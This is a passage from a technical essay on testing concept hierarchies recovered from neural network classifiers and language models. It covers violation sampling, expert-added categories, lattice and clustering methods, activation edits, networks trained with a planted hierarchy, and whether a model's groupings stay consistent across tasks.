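With the same numbers, a search can need far fewer pictures than random sampling. Half of the pictures labelled both "flies" and "swims" break f → w, so checking five of them gives a 97 percent chance of finding a violation. Random sampling needs 149 "flies" pictures for a slightly lower chance.

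An expert is good at suggesting where to look for exceptions. A zoologist asked what might be in mid-air without wings could think of leaping dolphins and flying squirrels as well as flying fish. A program can help by ranking the "flies" pictures on their "winged" score. Pictures just above the threshold only narrowly satisfy the rule, so more pictures of the same kind may break it.

A program can also alter a picture step by step to lower its "winged" score while keeping its "flies" score above the threshold. But tiny changes to the pixels can push many networks to almost any label, so an unrestricted search would "refute" nearly every rule, including those that hold for all ordinary photographs. If the hierarchy is meant to describe how the classifier sorts photographs, the analyst should accept only violations that occur in real ones.

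One photograph of a flying fish refutes f → w as an exact rule, however the analyst found it. But the share of violations among hand-picked pictures is not an estimate of how often the rule fails, and a search that finds no violations does not put an upper bound on that rate. A report on a rule should therefore give the result of the random sample and describe the search separately.

### Categories that the expert added

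Violation rates provide little evidence about a category such as "harp", which an expert might add above "kythara" and "aeols-harp", because a detector trained on both instruments will usually respond to both. The transfer test from concept exploration avoids this problem.

A second test uses the classifier's mistakes and needs no detector. If the classifier treats harps as a group, it should mislabel a kythara as another harp more often than as a violin or guitar. The analyst should compare this with how often it mislabels other instruments as harps, because it may give harp labels to everything with strings.

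### Hierarchies computed without an expert

Another check is to compute a second hierarchy from the model without questioning anyone, then compare it with the recovered one. The yes-or-no tables of Hirth and Hanika and the pronoun rules of Blum and colleagues can be used for this. Three other methods produce hierarchies, or evidence of them, in quite different ways.

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, build a concept lattice from BERT models. They use sentences with a gap for an object and a gap for an attribute, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___." With one gap filled, the model gives a probability for each word that could fill the other. Xiong and Staab combine the probabilities from three differently worded sentences, rescale their logarithms to run from 0 to 1, and put a cross in a table of objects and attributes wherever the value exceeds a threshold. They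 then derive the lattice from the table in the usual way. One category, for which nobody had supplied a name, contains regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg.

Xiong and Staab scored the method against three tables of facts, about official languages, animal behaviour and symptoms of diseases. On the language table, BERT-base ranked the right answer first 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a simpler method that measures distances between word vectors. On animal behaviour, BERT-base did so only 8 percent of the time. They suggest that this is because Wikipedia, on which BERT was trained, mentions regions and their languages more often than animals and their behaviours. Part of the gap may also come from the measure. If an animal has ten correct behaviours, only one can rank first at a time, so even a perfect ranking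 would score only 10 percent.

The second test was to determine whether an object belongs to a given category, meaning that it has all the category's attributes. BERT-base reached an F1 score of 0.703 for languages and 0.643 for animals. On diseases, ordinary BERT models scored close to zero, while BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical texts, reached 0.611. All these scores measure a model's factual accuracy. Choosing the threshold by performance on these tasks, where a value of about 0.6 worked best, adds to the problem because it selects the version of the model's hierarchy that best matches the facts.

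In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) study CLIP, a family of networks that convert pictures and texts into vectors in the same space. They enter ten classes, such as "cat", "horse" and "truck", as texts of the form "a photo of a cat". A clustering program merges the closest vectors into groups, then keeps merging groups until they form one tree. Each broader category gets the average vector of its members and is named after the nearest candidate in a public database of everyday concepts. To classify a picture, the program starts at the top of the tree and moves to the closer branch at each split.

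With the largest CLIP model, the tree put 92 percent of test pictures in the class people had assigned. Comparing each picture directly with all ten classes did so for 95 percent. Keser and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and call the ratio, 0.97, fidelity. A smaller model, ResNet-50, also has a ratio of 0.97, from accuracies of 67 and 69 percent. But two methods can be equally accurate and still give different answers. For the large model, the tree and the direct comparison could disagree on up to 13 percent of the pictures, since one is wrong on 8 percent and the other on 5. For ResNet-50, they could disagree on up to 64 percent. Keser and colleagues recommend that future work compare the two methods' predictions with each other, which requires no human labels.

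Clustering also returns a tree for any set of vectors, even random ones. With bare class names instead of "a photo of a ...", the ResNet-50 tree scored only 46 percent. One ResNet-50 tree with about that accuracy tested first for vehicles and then for meat. This may be a quirk of the model, or "meat" may just have been the nearest name on the list. A person reading the tree can't tell which. Keser and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

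The third method looks at neurons in language models. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, call a neuron an "expert" for a concept if its activation separates sentences about the concept from other sentences. No human experts are involved. For each concept, they used 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things. They took ten broad concepts with four narrower ones each, such as "animal" with "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", and counted how many of the expert neurons shared by all four narrow concepts were also experts for the broad one.

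In Pythia 12B, the largest model studied, the share was 42 percent for animals and ranged from 32 percent for occupations to 76 percent for sports. The share never exceeded 15 percent when broad concepts were paired with the wrong narrow ones. The overlap between two words' neurons also had a correlation of 0.79 with people's judgments of how similar the words are, close to the 0.84 correlation between different people's judgments.

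The overlap is evidence that related concepts share mechanisms, but weaker evidence that one contains another. In a table with concepts as rows and neurons as columns, "animal" would be broader than "dog" only if every neuron for "animal" were also a neuron for "dog". The measure instead starts with the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", and checks how many also belong to "animal". More than half don't, perhaps because all four animals are mammals with four legs and fur. The test sentences could also inflate the overlap, since a factual description of dogs is likely to mention animals.

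| Model | Source of the hierarchy | Standard of comparison | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | probabilities of words in gaps | facts about official languages | F1 of 0.703 | 0.214 |
| CLIP, largest version | clusters of ten class descriptions | human labels for pictures | 92% accuracy | 95% without the tree |
| Pythia 12B | neurons shared between concepts | ten hand-made groups of concepts | 32–76% shared | 0.6–15% |

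None of the standards in the third column is the model itself, so a zoologically correct tree would score well even for the classifier that groups whales with fish.

WordNet, which many studies use as a standard, is a doubtful guide for image models in particular. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, compared the similarities among 50 concepts in WordNet with those in several image models. They found no alignment until they trained the models further on brain scans of people looking at pictures. If someone recovered a hierarchy from one of those models before the extra training, a close match to WordNet would therefore be a warning sign.

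Keser and colleagues also tested CLIP against WordNet by adding the names of WordNet's broader categories to each class description. This cut the largest model's accuracy from 95 to 52 percent. Category names chosen by GPT-4 cut it to 54 percent, while names from the model's own tree cut it only to 92 percent. They conclude that what the model has learned conflicts with parts of the outside hierarchies. However, the errors were concentrated in classes whose parents had technical names such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", so unfamiliar words in the prompt may explain much of the drop. Testing equally unfamiliar words unrelated to the class would help separate the two explanations.

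A useful check is to compare the expert's rules with those a program computes from the same columns and starting collection. The program accepts every regularity in the collection, including accidental ones. The expert can reject some of these, and each rejection predicts that the classifier will break the rule on new pictures, which can be tested. If the program finds 40 rules, the expert rejects ten, and the classifier breaks seven of those ten on new pictures, the expert has improved the result. If the classifier breaks none of them, the expert was probably describing the world rather than the classifier, and the program alone would have done better.

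### Changing a category inside the model

A rule can hold on every picture without the model using one category to infer the other. The classifier might recognise birds by their beaks and wings by their shape, and b → w would still hold because every picture with a beak also has wings. To find out whether the two categories are connected inside the network, the analyst has to change one and check whether the other changes.

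Suppose the analyst has found directions in activation space for "winged" and "bird", and can remove or add either one while the classifier processes a picture. If both rules of the running example reflect how the network works, the labels should change as follows.

| Picture | Labels before | Edit | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | b, w, f | remove "winged" | f |
| sparrow | b, w, f | remove "bird" | w, f |
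| trout | s | add "bird" | b, w, s |
| trout | s | add "winged" | b, w, s |

The first two rows show the asymmetry we would expect if the network treats birds as a kind of winged thing. A sparrow without "winged" can no longer be a bird, but a sparrow without "bird" can still be winged, as a bat is. If each removal also removed the other label, the network would be treating the two as one category, and if neither did, it would be arriving at the labels separately. The last row tests ws → b, the rule that any winged thing that swims is a bird, by adding "winged" to a trout, which already swims.

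The analyst should also make an equally large change in a random direction, since any strong disturbance can remove a label. The result also depends on the edit's strength. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) inserts the concept "animals" into a language model at different strengths. In one setting, a measure of accuracy rises from 0.49 to 0.94 as the inserted value goes from 10 to 100, then falls to 0.68 at 500. Trying many strengths and reporting only the one that fits the hierarchy therefore doesn't test the hierarchy.

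The most relevant experiments on hierarchies edit the narrow concept. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied four language models and five subject areas, using chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They kept only the links that a model got right in a multiple-choice test. Then, for each subject area and level, they approximated the model's step from the narrower concept to the broader one with a linear map. They inverted this map to get a direction for each broader concept, such as "part of France".

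The program uses these directions to read and edit links. To read a link, it finds the direction that best matches the model's representation of "Paris". To edit it, the program subtracts "part of France" from that representation, adds "part of Germany", and has the model complete "Paris is part of". An edit succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". The results for two of the models show that success at reading and success at editing can differ widely.

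| Subject | Llama 3.2 3B: links read correctly | Llama 3.2 3B: successful edits | Qwen3 14B: links read correctly | Qwen3 14B: successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the program read 80 percent of the links correctly but could change only 12 percent. A model can thus contain information about a category without the analyst being able to control how the model uses it.

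A failed edit is weak evidence against a hierarchy, because the direction used for the edit may be inaccurate. For people in Llama 3.1 8B, 65 percent of edits succeeded with the linear maps, but only 10 percent succeeded with a cruder method that averages the representations of the narrower concepts. A successful edit is also limited evidence, because "Germany" only has to become more probable than "France", and a third answer may be more probable than either.

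One example from Llama 3.1 8B resembles the classifier that sorts by body shape. The program correctly read "dolphin" as a cetacean (whales and dolphins), but at the next level it read "fish" instead of "mammal". The model itself should have answered "mammal", because Sakata and colleagues had filtered out links it got wrong. The model's answers and its internal groupings may differ here. But the method was wrong about more than a quarter of the organisms in this model, so the mistake could just as easily come from the method.

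The edits could also test containment, which their measure of success doesn't include. Another edit moved the Indian city of Silvassa to Japan. If the model uses the hierarchy, it should now also place Silvassa in Eastern Asia, even though nobody edited that level. The converse test would move Japan out of Asia and check whether Tokyo and Osaka move too. If editing a broad category also moved its subcategories and changed nothing else, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the hierarchy than any number of rules that hold on photographs.

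### Models with a planted hierarchy

Even a successful edit doesn't show how well the questioning works, because nobody knows the complete hierarchy of an ordinary network. A fairer test uses a network trained to have a particular hierarchy. The expert questions it as usual without seeing the training plan, and the analyst counts how many of the intended rules the questioning recovers and how many false ones it produces.

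The lattice-guided networks of Vemuri and colleagues are the closest candidates. The lattice also determines which groups of classes each stage of these networks should tell apart. An early stage might use "whiskers" and "fur" to narrow the choice to cats, dogs, lions and tigers, and a later stage might use "domesticated" to narrow it to cats and dogs. On pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, the networks were 91.9 percent accurate, compared with 88.3 percent for a standard network with a single layer of attributes.

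A network trained on a lattice may not actually use it, so the analyst has to check whether it does before using the lattice as an answer key. In one experiment, Vemuri and colleagues switched off a random 1 percent of the attributes. They did the same to networks trained on hierarchies that GPT-4 had proposed.

| Dataset | Lattice: accuracy before | Lattice: accuracy after | GPT-4 hierarchy: accuracy before | GPT-4 hierarchy: accuracy after |
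|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.9 | 60.6 | 91.5 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR100 | 79.5 | 51.1 | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 92.3 |

A large drop suggests that the network needs the attributes to reach its decision, while a small one suggests concept leakage, in which the network passes information about the class along some other route. By this standard, the lattice-guided networks depend on their attributes for the first two datasets but hardly at all for the animals, either because of leakage or because the remaining attributes made up for the missing ones. The ImageNet100 network would therefore be a better test case than the animal one, although its sensitivity to individual attributes doesn't prove that it satisfies every implication in the lattice.

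In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) generated pictures of kitchens in which they knew every ingredient. They trained a network with labels for broad concepts such as "contains fruit", but not for narrower ones such as "contains apples" or "contains green apples". They then used a two-level sparse autoencoder to look for the narrower concepts in the network's representations. Finally, they trained a second network, called a Deep-HiCEM, on both the broad labels and the discovered concepts, and matched the discovered concepts with the known ingredients.

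Hill and colleagues scored the matches by the chance that a picture with the ingredient gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties such as green apples. Two features of the method make these scores easier to reach. A discovered concept counted as a match only if it scored above 0.7 in the matching step, so concepts the method failed to find didn't lower the average. The Deep-HiCEM's design also allows a narrower concept to be present only under a fixed condition on its parent, which builds containment into the result. When the team corrected the Deep-HiCEM's values for the discovered concepts, its accuracy often improved, but correcting some concepts lowered it, particularly on the kitchen pictures. They suspect that some of the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased.

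The kitchen pictures would suit attribute exploration well because their recipes imply rules that are false of real food. For instance, meat occurs only in the carbonara recipe, which always includes spaghetti, so a network trained on these pictures may have learned meat → spaghetti. An expert who rejects this rule because many meals contain meat without spaghetti is answering about real food rather than the network, and we can catch the mistake immediately by checking the answer key.

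The same idea can test whether the expert is describing the model or the world. The analyst trains two classifiers on the same pictures with the same set of labels, but labels whales as mammals for one and as fish for the other. After checking on new pictures that both classifiers have learned this, the analyst gives an expert the same kind of evidence about each, without revealing which is which. Correct hierarchies for the two classifiers would differ in their rules about whales. If the expert returns the textbook hierarchy both times, the answers describe whales rather than the classifiers, however carefully the analyst worded the questions. The expert also has to do better than a program that computes rules from the same evidence.

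No published study seems to have done this, or to have completed any exploration of a modern neural network with human experts and then tested the result on the network. Vemuri and colleagues and Hill and colleagues built their networks mainly to make decisions easier to understand and correct. But a trial on one of those networks would tell us more about whether the questioning works than recovering another hierarchy from a network whose true hierarchy is unknown.

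### Whether there is one hierarchy to recover

All these tests assume that the model has a hierarchy that stays the same from one task to the next. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, give a reason to doubt this for language models. They used three methods to measure how similar people find 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. One group had listed features of each thing, another picked which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and the last group rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7.

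The groups differed in language and country as well as task. Even so, the distances from the feature lists accounted for 96 percent of the variation in those from the word choices and 84 percent of the variation in those from the ratings. The distances from the choices and the ratings shared 72 percent of their variation. Suresh and colleagues then gave the same three tasks to GPT-3 and two of them to models from the FLAN family. On any single task, the models' answers agreed fairly well with people's. Across tasks, a single model's answers were less consistent than those of people from different countries.

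The experiment measures similarity, not containment. A model could rate a crocodile and a lizard as very similar in one task and only moderately similar in another, and still put both under "reptile" every time. The high figures for people are also less impressive than they look, because the materials come from two very different groups. If two tasks both separate tools from reptiles, their results will match on most of the variation, even if they differ on everything within the groups. GPT-3 and the FLAN models are several generations old, and later models may differ in how consistent they are.

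Still, the result is a good reason not to generalise from one task. Sakata and colleagues found a related limit inside their models. The information about hierarchies lay in a small part of the activation space, about 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand, but this part differed from subject to subject. The hierarchies of places and organisms had similar shapes but lay in different parts of the space. Detectors that work for one subject may therefore fail for another, and an analyst who wants a single hierarchy covering both has to test each subject separately.

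Stability is easy to test in exploration because different tasks can take the place of experts who disagree. The analyst fills in one table from the model's answers to questions, another from a sorting task and perhaps a third from its choices of the odd one out. Felde and Stumme's method for shared views then finds which rules hold in every table and which in only some.

Some rules will differ between tables by chance. Before attributing the differences to the task, the analyst should repeat each task with new pictures or new wording and count how many rules change. If repeating the sorting task changes 5 percent of the rules and switching from sorting to questions changes 40 percent, the model groups things differently in the two tasks, and each needs its own hierarchy. If repeating the sorting task also changes 40 percent, the tables are too noisy to support any hierarchy, and asking the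 expert more questions won't help.
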